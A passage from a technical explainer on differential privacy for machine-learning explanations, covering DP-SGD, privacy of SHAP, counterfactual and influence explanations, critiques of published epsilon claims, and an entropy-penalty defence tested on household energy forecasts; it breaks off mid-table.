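No useful release can rule out every inference that combines it with outside knowledge. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that this goal is unattainable. In her example, an attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights then reveals Gross's exact height, even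 though she isn't in the database.

The general proof replaces the remark about height with an encrypted secret. Someone who knows the database encrypts a private fact, using the answers in the upcoming release as the key, and gives the encrypted text to the attacker. The attacker cannot read it until the answers are released. With a version of the key that tolerates small errors, the argument also works for noisy releases. Any useful release is vulnerable to this attack because it must contain information that people could not have predicted.

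Dwork instead compared what a release discloses with a person's record in the database and without it. Gross's height is disclosed either way, so the release has not harmed her by using her data. A stricter definition could treat every pair of datasets as neighbours, including pairs with no record in common. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes this as a restatement of Dalenius's goal and finds that releases that satisfy it are almost useless.

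## Does training a model privately also protect its explanations?

The lender could add noise once, while training the model, instead of adding it to every report. This protects the people in the training data however many explanations the lender gives, as long as the explanation software doesn't reuse their records. A lot of explanation software does reuse them. Private training also produces a different model, whose explanations can differ greatly from the original model's.

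### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary gradient descent takes a batch of records, works out how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the error on them, and shifts the weights to reduce that error. One odd record can have a very large influence on the shift. DP-SGD limits that influence and hides what remains under noise. If the lender trains its formula on the records of 10,000 customers, each step goes like this:

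1. The software includes each record in the batch with the same small probability, say 1%, which gives about 100 records.
2. For each record separately, it computes a gradient, the derivative of the error with respect to each weight. (The input gradients used as attributions are derivatives with respect to the features instead.)
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed bound C. Take C = 5 and only the weights on income and debt. A typical customer's gradient of (1.8, −2.4) has length 3 and stays as it is. The customer who earns £240,000 has a gradient of (−24, 7), which has length 25, so the software scales it down to (−4.8, 1.4).
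4. It adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the total, divides by the batch size and moves the weights.

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, writes the whole step as

θ_new = θ − λ × [ (1/B) Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/B) ξ ], with clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

where θ is the weights, λ sets the size of the step, B is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient of record i and ξ is standard normal noise.

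Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record changes the total by at most C. This bounds the total's sensitivity, so each step is an instance of the Gaussian mechanism. Each record is used in only about 1% of the steps, and the attacker doesn't know which, so the privacy loss per step is smaller than if every step used every record. A program called a privacy accountant adds up the losses from all the steps and gives the final ε and δ.

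Clipping most affects people whose data is unusual. As Cresswell explains, a model tends to make larger errors on underrepresented groups, so their gradients are longer and clipping shortens them more. The model's accuracy then falls further for these groups than for everyone else.

### Why explanations inherit the guarantee

DP-SGD outputs a set of weights. Let M be the training procedure and E the software that turns the weights into attributions for Asha's application. For any set S of possible attributions, let T be the set of weights that lead to attributions in S. Then

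Pr[E(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[E(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The equalities hold because the attributions fall in S exactly when the weights fall in T. The inequality is the training procedure's privacy guarantee. LIME and most SHAP software also make random choices of their own, but the argument holds for every outcome of those choices, so it also holds on average.

Releasing more explanations doesn't weaken the guarantee, which already holds against someone who has the weights and can compute as many explanations as they like. A million input gradients from a model trained with ε = 1 still have a total ε of 1.

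*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that, for this to hold, the later computation must be "data-independent". E may use the weights, Asha's application and public information, but not the training records.

### When the software reads the records again

In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, Patel, Shokri and Zick say it is standard practice to use the training set to generate explanations. This makes sense because reference data that doesn't resemble the training data can produce explanations of how the model behaves on inputs it was never meant to handle.

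Suppose the lender trains its formula with ε = 1 and then computes attributions using the exact average income of the same customers. The exact average has no privacy guarantee, so neither do the attributions. If the lender instead releases a noisy average at ε = 0.5, the total ε for those customers is 1.5. If it takes the average from published census figures, the total stays at 1, but Ben's attribution now compares him with the general population, which may not be the comparison he wants.

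The table shows which explanations of a privately trained model keep the guarantee for the training records.

| Explanation | What the software reads besides the model and the explained record | Guarantee kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Nothing | Yes |
| SHAP with public background records | Public records | Yes |
| SHAP with training records as background | Training records | No |
| Counterfactual found by searching the model, with a preset distance scale | Nothing | Yes |
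| Counterfactual built from the nearest training record | Training records | No |
| Prototypes or nearest neighbours from the training set | Training records | No |
| Influence functions, which estimate each training record's effect on a prediction | Training records | No |

A privacy guarantee can also cover only part of the training data. Many developers start from a model that someone else trained without differential privacy and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on their own records. Explanations of the resulting model inherit a guarantee that covers the fine-tuning records but not the earlier data.

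DP-SGD doesn't protect the explained record either, because an application like Carla's arrives after training has finished.

### Language models and quoted training text

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, the one-billion-parameter language model was the largest openly available model trained from the start with differential privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They used batches of about 518,000 text sequences, so the noise in each weight's averaged gradient could have a standard deviation of only about a millionth of the clipping bound.

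The guarantee protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not a whole document or a person. The training software split long documents across several sequences, and it could include the same document up to seven times, each time as a separate sequence. By group privacy, a document that fills one sequence and appears seven times has an ε of 14, which sets no useful limit on an attack. The guarantee is even weaker for someone who wrote hundreds of documents.

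These are worst cases, and the model did much better when tested for copying. Sinha and colleagues took about a million training passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its next 50 with the original. They detected no exact or near copies, whereas every Gemma model trained without privacy produced some. An attacker might still be able to detect that a passage was in the training data without getting the model to repeat it. Private training also made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40% for a non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size.

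Researchers often explain a language model's internals by listing its features, which are patterns of internal activity that may correspond to a topic or a phrase. For each feature, they print the passages that activate it most strongly. If they take those passages from VaultGemma's training data, they publish training text, and the ε of the weights does not prevent this. They could avoid this by taking the passages from a separate public collection of text.

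Nobody seems to have measured an attack on such reports. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 attack studies in a search that ran until August 2026, and none of them targets a language model. If researchers say where they found a quoted passage, a reader can learn that it was in the training data without an attack. It is still unclear how much the choice of passages and their activation scores disclose about training text that the researchers did not quote.

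### An attack on privately trained models

In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) used DP-SGD to train the brain-wave model, which predicts whether a person's eyes are open. They then repeated their membership attack on it, with and without counterfactuals.

| | No private training | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the eye model | 96% | 90% | 88% | 87% | 82% |
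| Attack accuracy without counterfactuals | 58% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 26% |
| Attack accuracy with counterfactuals | 77% | 68% | 74% | 79% | 43% |

With counterfactuals, the attack was slightly more accurate at ε = 3 than against a model with no private training. This is consistent with the post-processing argument, because the ε in the table applies to the eye model but not to the counterfactuals. Ezzeddine and colleagues trained the counterfactual generator on the training data, and the method they used, NICE, builds counterfactuals from real records. Even if ε = 3 had applied to both, it would have allowed an attack to reach 95% accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

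The attack figures are also hard to interpret because the test must have used unequal numbers of members and non-members. With equal numbers, an attack that is right only 26% of the time can't have a precision above 50%, but Ezzeddine and colleagues report 67 to 69% for the privately trained models. With unequal numbers, an attack could gain accuracy just by giving the more common answer more often. Without private training, counterfactuals raised accuracy by 19 points but precision by only one, from 70% to 71%. The experiment shows that counterfactuals changed the attacker's answers a great deal, but it is much weaker evidence that they helped the attacker identify anyone with confidence. Settling that question would require true-positive rates at a low false-positive rate, which are not reported.

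### What private training does to the explanations

Patel and colleagues trained neural networks on 35,000 film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. Without privacy, the network classified 83.6% of new reviews correctly. With DP-SGD, accuracy fell to 81% at ε = 10, 74% at ε = 2 and 52% at ε = 0.5, barely better than chance. They then compared explanations of the private networks with the best explanation of the non-private one, and found the largest difference at ε = 0.5.

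There is little to explain in a network that has learned almost nothing, so this result partly reflects low accuracy. Patel and colleagues illustrate this with images from a network that recognizes facial expressions. At ε = 0.5, importance is scattered randomly over the face, and with weaker privacy the pixels around the lips start to matter. The distances they report also include noise from the explanation algorithm, which has its own privacy guarantee, so they don't measure the effect of private training alone.

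Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, trained three kinds of network to distinguish tuberculosis, pneumonia and normal lungs on chest X-rays, using six values of ε from 0.4 to 10. Where a private and a non-private network gave the same diagnosis, they compared the networks' attributions pixel by pixel. Low accuracy can't explain the results, because nearly all the private networks were about as accurate as the non-private ones, which scored around 96%.

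For two of the five explanation methods, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, the networks disagreed on whether a pixel counted for or against the diagnosis for more than 45% of pixels. Choosing for or against at random would give about 50%. For the other three methods, Manna and Sett ranked the pixels that counted in favour and correlated the two rankings. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. The average correlation never rose above 0.32, and weaker privacy did not reliably improve it.

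One of their other figures doesn't fit with the accuracies. Two networks that are each right about 95% of the time must agree on at least about 90% of images, but Manna and Sett report agreement above 50% in only about 70% of cases. Perhaps their measure corrects for chance. The main results also lack a control comparing non-private networks that start from different random weights. Such networks can reach the same diagnoses in different ways, and without knowing how much their attributions differ, it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to privacy. These differences may have been especially likely here because the tuberculosis and pneumonia images came from different collections, so a network could have told them apart by how the hospitals took the pictures.

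Manna and Sett conclude that standard explanation methods don't work with privately trained models, but the low correlations show only that explanations of one network are a poor guide to the other. A good explanation of a different network ought to look different. If a hospital uses the private network, its auditor needs to know how that network makes decisions.

A researcher can check whether an explanation describes the private model itself by testing it on that model. In *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024) did this for nine explanation methods on eleven datasets of images and time series, mostly with ε around 5. In one test, they covered patches of an image, starting with those the explanation marks as most important, and recorded how fast the model's confidence fell. It should fall quickly if the explanation is right. They also measured how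 much importance varies between neighbouring pixels, because people find scattered maps hard to read.

In one study, differential privacy made explanations harder to read and "potentially" less faithful to the model. Cresswell cites the same study for "severe deterioration" in faithfulness, a stronger claim than the one in the study's own summary. Explanations from methods such as LIME, which alter the input and measure how the prediction changes, deteriorated less than those from gradient-based methods. An operator who has already decided to train privately could therefore choose a method like LIME, provided that the software doesn't draw its alterations from the training records.

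Private training can also reduce accuracy. Saifullah and colleagues adjusted each model's settings to limit the loss, because they expected a much less accurate model to have worse attributions, but the loss was still large on some datasets. One network's accuracy on a set of everyday photographs fell from 87% to 59% at ε = 5, although another's accuracy at spotting anomalies in synthetic sensor data fell only from 98.7% to 97.0%. On readings from semiconductor manufacturing, two different private networks both scored exactly 89.21%, which suggests that they gave every example the same answer, leaving little for an explanation method to explain.

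Private training can even flatten explanations without anyone asking it to. Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, trained decision trees to predict household energy use. A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the humidity in a room is above 40%, and ordinary training picks whichever question improves the prediction most. Their version picks at random, giving each question a weight of

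exp(ε × gain / (2 × sensitivity))

where gain is the improvement. If gains run from 0 to 1 and the sensitivity is 1, then at ε = 0.01 the best question is only 0.5% more likely to be picked than a useless one. The trees ended up spreading importance over all the features, while their squared error rose by just 1.18%.

These trees have flat importance because the software chose their splits almost at random. The flatness doesn't protect anybody. As Oliveira and colleagues describe the algorithm, the randomness doesn't fully protect people because the split thresholds come from values in the data. If only one record has a humidity reading of 43.7%, a tree that splits at 43.7% reveals that the record was in the data, and the stated ε does not account for this disclosure.

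## Can the explanation itself be computed with a privacy guarantee?

Private training protects the people in the training set, but not the records that the explanation software reads afterwards. An operator can protect those records too by adding noise while computing the explanation. The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity, which is how much the explanation can change when one record changes. An explanation fitted to a million reference records barely changes when one of them does, whereas an explanation of Ben's application depends heavily on Ben's own figures.

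### Fitting an explanation with noise

The algorithm in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, first released in 2020 and published at the FAccT conference in 2022, protects the reference records. Like LIME, it explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around it, but it fits to real records instead of altered copies. To explain an application z, it looks for the attributions φ that make this error as small as possible:

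L(φ) = (1/m) × Σ α(r) × (φ·(x − z) − f(x))²

The sum runs over m reference records x. For each record, f(x) is the real model's output, either +1 or −1, and φ·(x − z) is the linear model's approximation of it. The weight α(r) shrinks as the distance r between x and z grows, so nearby records count most. The algorithm also keeps the length of φ at or below 1.

Ordinary software would minimise this error by gradient descent. One reference record at distance r can change the gradient by up to 2α(r) × r(r + 1)/m, which has no upper limit if distant records keep too much weight. Patel and colleagues prove that the change stays within c/m for every possible record if and only if

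α(r) ≤ c / (2r(r + 1))

where c is a constant. With c = 1, a record at distance 1 can have a weight of at most 0.25, and one at distance 3 at most 0.042. Either record can then change the gradient by at most 1/m. The condition is easy to get wrong. Patel and colleagues offer e^(−r²) as a weight that satisfies it with c = 1, but at distance 1 that weight is 0.37. It needs a c of about 1.53, and therefore about half as much noise again.

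With the sensitivity bounded, the algorithm works much like DP-SGD:

1. It starts from any φ of length 1 or less.
2. It computes the gradient over all the reference records and adds Gaussian noise to each coordinate.
3. It moves φ a short way against the noisy gradient, and shortens φ if its length now exceeds 1.
4. It repeats this T times and releases the final φ.

For c = 1, the noise has standard deviation

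σ = √(16T × ln(e + √T × ε/δ) × ln(T/δ)) / (mε)

which covers all T steps together. Suppose the lender wants ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ and allows 100 steps. With 10,000 reference records, σ is 0.64. The gradient itself can't be longer than 1, so the noise drowns most of it. With a million reference records, σ is 0.0064 and the fit can be good.

The error bound shows the same dependence. With the best choice of T and n features, the expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by no more than the order of

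√n × ln(m/√n) / (mε)

leaving out a factor that depends on δ. Ten times as many reference records cut the excess almost tenfold, and four times as many features roughly double it.

Patel and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 8.8 million film reviews, representing each by which of 500 common words it contained. At ε = 0.1, they explained 1,000 reviews and compared the five most influential words with those chosen by two non-private methods, LIME and MIM. On average, the private explanation shared 3.9 of its five words with LIME and 2.6 with MIM. They don't report how many words LIME and MIM share, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the noise. They also used the reviews' true labels in place of a trained model's answers, so the explanations describe which words go with praise or criticism.

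Results were worse on a smaller dataset of 12,156 face images, each with 2,304 pixels. The excess error at ε = 0.1 was 0.0022, about five times the excess error for the reviews, and the explanations looked meaningful only when ε was above 0.07.

### Paying for many explanations

Each new explanation uses the reference records again and adds to the total privacy loss, so a fixed privacy budget covers only a limited number of explanations. By simple addition, 1,500 explanations at ε = 0.01 have a total ε of 15. A tighter composition rule lowers this to about 2.35 if the lender accepts an additional δ of 10⁻⁷.

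An adaptive version of the algorithm uses less of the privacy budget by reusing explanations it has already released. If a new application is very close to one it has explained from scratch, it returns the same explanation without using any of the budget. Otherwise, it starts gradient descent from an earlier explanation that already fits the new application fairly well, so it needs fewer steps. Choosing that starting point requires another look at the reference records, so the algorithm chooses at random, favouring good fits, and counts this choice against the budget.

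In batches of 1,500 queries, the adaptive version used most of its budget on the first hundred or so. Only 94 of the 4,500 queries on the film reviews needed the full 300 steps. Queries used more of the budget when they came from sparse regions of the data, where they had fewer useful neighbours, or when the model was overfitted. In samples of 500 queries, an average of 87 needed a full computation when the model overfitted, compared with 58 when it did not. People with unusual records may therefore receive worse explanations or use up more of the budget.

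The 2020 pseudocode leaves a gap in the guarantee for this adaptive version. After choosing a starting point, the software computes the exact size of the gradient there and uses it to set the noise level and the number of steps. This computation uses the reference records again, but the privacy budget doesn't include it. Adding a small amount of noise to the gradient size would close the gap, since one record can change it by only about 1/m. The basic algorithm doesn't have this problem because it uses the same settings for every query.

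After the privacy budget runs out, a final phase can keep answering queries indefinitely. It treats the earlier queries as a new set of reference records, uses their private explanations to estimate the model's answers, and fits each new explanation to those estimates. This is post-processing because it never returns to the original records, so it causes no further privacy loss, but the explanations are less accurate.

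The last phase avoids further privacy loss only for the original reference records. Patel and colleagues assume that one adversary sends all the queries and so already knows them. At the lender, the queries would be applications from Asha, Ben and many others, and these would become the new reference data, with no noise to protect them from whoever asks next.

### Why the training records need separate protection

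The limit of c/m applies when a reference record changes but the model stays the same. Removing a training record changes the model, which could alter its outputs for all m reference records. The gradient could then change by 2c, which is 2m times the c/m limit.

Patel and colleagues therefore prove two results. If the operator trained the model with differential privacy, the explanations keep that guarantee. For any other model, their theorem bounds the privacy loss for the training records only at O(mε), where m is the number of reference records. With 10,000 reference records and ε = 0.1, that is around 1,000, which is too large to set a useful limit on an attack. Adding reference records makes the explanations more accurate but weakens this guarantee.

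Some models do leak this much, so a better proof would not help. For example, a training procedure could produce a model that answers +1 to every input if a certain customer's record is in the training set, and −1 if it isn't. The best-fitting attributions in the two cases are exact opposites, so any explanation accurate enough to get the signs right discloses whether the record was in the training set.

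The distinction matters when the same records are used both to train the model and to explain it. In one experiment, Patel and colleagues trained a model on census data and used the entire dataset as reference data. Their stated ε limits what the explanations disclose about a person through the reference data, but not through the model.

### Adding noise to finished attributions

Computing attributions in the usual way and adding noise at the end would be simpler, but the result can be almost pure noise. Suppose a model has ten features, the software reports each feature's share of the total importance, so that the shares sum to one, and the operator wants to protect the explained record with ε = 1. All the importance might be on income for one person and on debt for another. Replacing the first person's record with the second's lowers one share by 1 and raises another by 1, so the sensitivity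 is 2. The Laplace mechanism then needs to add noise of scale 2 to every share, although the average share is only 0.1.

A cleverer mechanism couldn't rescue it. Suppose it only has to name the feature with the largest share. With ε = 1, it can name income for a person whose largest share is income at most e times as often as for a person whose largest share is debt, where e is about 2.7. Let p be its average chance of being right over the ten possible answers. The remaining 1 − p is spread over nine wrong answers, so

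p ≤ e × (1 − p)/9, which gives p ≤ 23%

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and no private report on a single record can do much better at ε = 1.

Averages over many records need much less noise. If the operator averages the shares over 5,000 explained records, replacing one record changes the average by at most 2/5,000 = 0.0004. Laplace noise of scale 0.0004 is enough for ε = 1, and it is 250 times smaller than the average share. Such an average can't explain why the lender rejected Ben, but it may help an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on in general.

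This calculation holds only for a fixed model. If the 5,000 explained records were also the training records, replacing one could change the model and therefore all 5,000 sets of shares, so the sensitivity of the average would go back up to 2. The operator could avoid this by training the model privately or by averaging over people outside the training set.

Some researchers have nevertheless added noise to individual attributions and measured the effect on attacks. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) repeated Duddu and Boutet's attack, which infers attributes such as race and sex, on four datasets. They compared noisy attributions with private training and with training on synthetic data. In the best case across these defences, the risk of the attack fell by 49.47% while the explanations kept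 their quality. For the noisy attributions they chose ε = 1, because smaller values made no substantial difference to the attack. They added the noise to each attribution separately, so if each has an ε of 1, the 127 attributions for one hospital patient have a total ε of 127.

### Hiding which features matter most

Noise can also protect the model's ranking of its features, which operators may want because of an attack on malware classifiers by Severi and colleagues. The attacker submits many files, adds up the SHAP values in the reports, and finds the features that push the classifier most strongly toward labeling a file harmless. The attacker then plants a pattern of those features in harmless files that the operator will use for training. The classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless files, and later lets through malware that contains it.

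*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) defends against this with a form of randomised response. The software adds up each feature's SHAP values over the operator's own data and ranks the features by their totals. Each of the top k features then either keeps its rank or swaps with one of the next τ features, and swaps that damage the explanations less are more likely. For each file a user submits, the software adjusts the file's SHAP values as little as possible so that their order reflects the swaps. It chooses the swaps at random only once, so an attacker can't average them away by sending more queries.

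With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack on one classifier succeeded 77.8% of the time without the defence and 10.2% at ε = 1. However, the defence makes the ranking much less accurate. The privacy losses of the k features add up, so if ten features share ε = 1 equally, each has an ε of 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues set τ to 50, so if all swaps do equal damage, each top feature keeps its place only about 2% of the time.

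They report that the explanations are still about as faithful as the originals, but their test would barely detect the swaps. It erases the most important 20% of features and measures how much the prediction changes. The classifier has 2,351 features, so 20% is 470, and the swaps mostly exchange features within that group. But someone who reads only the first ten features would see a very different list.

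XRAND's proof covers only the random swaps in the overall ranking. To adjust the report for a particular file, XRAND reads that file's exact SHAP values again and leaves most of them unchanged. It therefore gives no guarantee to the people whose records were used for training or to whoever submitted the file.

### Counterfactuals and influence scores

Counterfactuals pose a similar problem, because the software has to know where the model's decision boundary lies. Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, worked with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The smallest change that takes an applicant x to the boundary is then

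change = (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖² × w

where f(x) is the applicant's score, s is the score at the boundary and w is the list of weights. Their method, Laplace Recourse, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the predicted probability, converts the result back into a score and puts it into this formula. They argue that everything after the noise is post-processing, so the counterfactual has the same ε.

But the formula also contains w, which is computed from the training data without noise. With the lender's weights, every recommended change is in the ratio 1 : −0.5 : 0.5 : −1, however noisy its size is, so one counterfactual reveals the relative weights exactly. If removing a training record alters that ratio at all, no privacy guarantee with a finite ε holds.

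The membership attacks that Huang and colleagues tried did not expose this. The attacks used only the length of the change, which was mostly noise, and the simplest one did no better than guessing. The noise can also make the advice counterproductive. For a rejected applicant whose true probability of approval is 30%, the noisy probability at ε = 1 exceeds 50% about 41% of the time, and the recommended change then makes approval less likely. Huang and colleagues also tried training the model privately, which does give a valid guarantee, but at ε = 1 accuracy on home-equity credit records fell from 85% to 56%.

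In *Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022) start from a typical approved applicant instead. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, and add noise to its training objective. They then average the compressed training records for each possible decision to get a prototype. The software searches near the "approved" prototype for a record that resembles the applicant and that the model would approve. If the prototypes are private, the search is post-processing with respect to them.

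However, the noise protects only the autoencoder, not the averages. Computing a prototype means reading the training records again, and Yang and colleagues add no noise when they do this. This is the same mistake as combining a privately trained formula with an exact average income. Adding a little noise to the averages would fix it. If each record becomes 16 numbers between 0 and 1, replacing one of 5,000 records changes the averages by at most 16/5,000 = 0.0032 in total, so noise of scale 0.032 would be enough for ε = 0.1. Their definition of privacy also keeps the model fixed when a training record changes, even though the model was trained on the same records.

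These counterfactuals worked fairly well as explanations. On the Adult census data with a stated ε of 0.025, 92% of them changed the model's prediction, compared with 97% for DiCE, a standard method. They also made the model harder to copy. An attacker with 2,000 ordinary counterfactuals built a copy with 83.1% accuracy, while one with 2,000 private counterfactuals reached only 66.5%. An attacker with no counterfactuals reached 75.2%, so using the private ones made the copy less accurate. The private counterfactuals could also mislead applicants, since 8% of them did not change the prediction.

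Influence scores are even harder to protect, because they are meant to measure the effect of a single training record, and differential privacy requires that effect to be small. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) traces the difficulty to how the scores are computed. A standard method multiplies a record's gradient by the inverse of the curvature of the training error. Where the error surface is nearly flat, this can enormously magnify the effect of one unusual record. The usual approximations tend to reduce the magnification but don't guarantee an upper limit, so they provide no bound on sensitivity for setting the amount of noise.

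Fu and colleagues suggest that an operator could show each person only the score of their own record. The guarantee would then limit what the score discloses about everyone else's records, but not how much it depends on the person's own. Patel and colleagues' algorithm works in much the same way. It protects the reference records but adds no noise to hide the application it explains.

### Checking a stated ε

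A reader can sometimes check a privacy claim from a few published settings. Gul and Homayounvala (2026) propose a method called DP-FedSHAP in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*. They simulate three banks that train a joint fraud detector without pooling their customers' transactions. For each transaction, the software computes 40 SHAP values, limits the length of the vector they form to 0.8, and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. They state that ε is 1.2.

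This would be correct if the sensitivity were 0.8. But 0.8 limits the straight-line length of one list, and the Laplace mechanism needs the largest possible sum of absolute changes between two lists. The arithmetic goes as follows:

1. Two lists of length 0.8 can point in opposite directions, so the straight-line distance between them can be 1.6.
2. If that distance is spread evenly over 40 values, each value changes by 1.6/√40, or about 0.25.
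3. The absolute changes then add up to 40 × 0.25, or more exactly √40 × 1.6 ≈ 10.1.
4. Dividing by the scale of the noise gives ε ≈ 10.1/0.67 ≈ 15.

An ε of 1.2 limits the change in any outcome's probability to a factor of 3.3, while an ε of 15 allows a factor of over three million. Achieving an ε of 1.2 would require noise with a scale of about 8.4, more than ten times the largest value an attribution can have after clipping.

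Even an ε of 15 covers only one list. Gul and Homayounvala describe the guarantee as "client-level", which would mean protecting everything a bank contributes. Each simulated bank has about 2,667 transactions, so if the software releases a list for every one, simple addition gives the bank a total ε of about 40,000.

They also generate the noise from a fixed random seed to make the experiment reproducible. A bank could not do this in a real deployment, because anyone who learned the seed could regenerate the noise and subtract it. If two releases used the same noise, subtracting one from the other would also cancel it.

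In Gul and Homayounvala's experiments, adding noise only to the explanations left the fraud detector as good as before, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.899. Adding noise of the same nominal ε to the model's decision trees instead reduced this to 0.504, about what guessing would achieve on their balanced data.

A membership attack on the explanations was right 61.7% of the time for a single central model, 51.6% for the joint model without noise, and 49.8% with DP-FedSHAP. Most of the drop therefore came before the noise was added. The attack was tested on 1,200 lists, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the last two results are too close to tell apart. These results come from one run with one seed. Earlier runs, which clipped members and non-members separately, gave accuracies from about 20% to 52%. Accuracy of 20% also indicates an effective attack, because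 reversing its answers makes it right 80% of the time.

Gul and Homayounvala also report that eight of the ten most important features stayed in the top ten after the noise was added, and that the feature rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.79. Those figures can hardly describe individual transactions. When 40 values have a combined length of 0.8, their typical size is at most 0.13, while the noise on each has a standard deviation of 0.94. Rankings could stay this similar only after averaging over many transactions. A customer who asked why the bank had blocked one payment would receive mostly noise.

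## How does an entropy penalty on attributions work, and what did its test show?

An entropy penalty adds no noise to the model or to its explanations. It changes what the model learns, so that exact attributions come out flatter. Sharma and colleagues, who proposed it in November 2025, train a model by minimising

loss = prediction error + λ × (α − H̄)²

The prediction error is the average squared error on a batch of training records. H̄ is the average attribution entropy of the same batch, α is the target for that average, and λ sets how much weight the target gets relative to accurate predictions.

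### One training step

Suppose the lender trains its formula this way, with α = 1.8 bits and λ = 0.5, and one batch contains only Asha and Ben.

1. The software scores both applications and computes the prediction error.
2. It computes both sets of attributions with the model's current weights. Their entropies are 2 and 0.848 bits, so H̄ is 1.424.
3. It adds 0.5 × (1.8 − 1.424)² ≈ 0.07 to the prediction error.
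4. It works out how a small change in each weight would affect this total, and shifts the weights to reduce it.

The average entropy is below the target, so the penalty favours weights that make the attributions more even, but changing the weights also changes the scores. If the lender cuts the weight on income from 1 to 0.1 and adjusts the constant so that an average applicant still scores 60, Ben's income attribution shrinks from −17 to −1.7 and his entropy rises to 1.96 bits. His score also rises from 46 to about 61, which is above the lender's threshold of 55, so he gets the loan. If income does predict repayment, such a change increases the prediction error, and λ determines how much the penalty can change the weights despite that error.

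Because the penalty applies to the batch average, it can fall to zero while one person's explanation stays concentrated. For example, if the penalty reaches zero at an average of 1.8 bits, a batch with nine applicants at 1.9 bits and one at 0.9 incurs no penalty. A record unusual enough for the model to memorise could well be the one at 0.9.

The second step can be slow because the software has to compute attributions for every batch and then differentiate through that computation. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), for example, training a large image network on attributions averaged over 32 reference samples took about 130 times as much computing time and about 3.5 times as much memory as training it on a kind of attribution that needs less computation. Sharma and colleagues don't say how they estimated SHAP values during training, or which α and λ they used.

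Researchers penalised attributions during training before anyone did so for privacy. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) defines an "attribution prior" as any penalty on a model's attributions, and uses three such penalties to improve performance. Other work has favoured low entropy rather than the high entropy sought for privacy. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses the same entropy formula to measure an explanation's complexity, on the grounds that people find concentrated explanations easier to understand, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses entropy this way.

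### Memorisation and concentrated attributions

The argument for the penalty depends on Sharma and colleagues' assumption that memorised records produce concentrated attributions. In their example, explanations that repeatedly highlight the kettle or the oven's extractor fan on winter evenings suggest that a household's data was in the training set and reveal the household's routine.

They don't test this assumption. Testing it would require comparing the entropy of explanations for training hours with the entropy for hours the model had never seen. Attributions can also be concentrated for reasons other than memorisation. A kettle draws a lot of power, so an accurate forecaster may give it a large attribution.

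### Three houses and three models

The data came from REFIT, a set of electricity readings from 20 British households between 2013 and 2015. Each house had one sensor for its total consumption and nine for individual appliances. Sharma and colleagues converted the readings from three houses to hourly values and trained separate models for each house to forecast its total consumption. They used roughly 12,000 hours per house for training and the next 3,000 for testing.

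All the models are LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. For each house, Sharma and colleagues trained one with the entropy penalty, one with no defence, and one with differential privacy. They then computed five measures, which they call attacks:

- **Entropy** is the attribution entropy of an explanation.
- **Similarity** is the cosine of the angle between the attributions for a test hour and those for a training hour. It is 1 if the two lists are proportional.
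- **Divergence** (Jensen–Shannon) compares the shares of importance in the two lists, and is 0 if they match.
- **Rank correlation** (Spearman's) compares the order in which the two lists rank the features.
- **Rank consistency** (Kendall's) also compares the order, by counting the pairs of features that both lists put the same way round.

The arrows in the table show which direction Sharma and colleagues count as better.

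| House | Model | Entropy ↑ | Similarity ↓ | Divergence ↑ | Rank correlation ↓ | Rank consistency ↓ | Forecast error ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entropy penalty | 6.03 | 0.1746 | 0.679 | 0.241 | 0.163 | 0.138 |
| 1 | No defence | 5.99 | 0.2344 | 0.644 | 0.289 | 0.201 | 0.124 |
| 1 | Private training | 5.27 | 0.1149 | 0.527 | 0.336 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| 2 | Entropy penalty | 6.22 | 0.0057 | 0.398 | 0.584 | 0.437 | 0.126 |
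| 2 | No defence | 5.34 | 0.0131 | 0.325 | 0.724 | 0.564 | 0.113 |
| 2 | Private training | 4.41 | 0.0061 | 0.270 | 0.744 | 0.691 | 0.123 |
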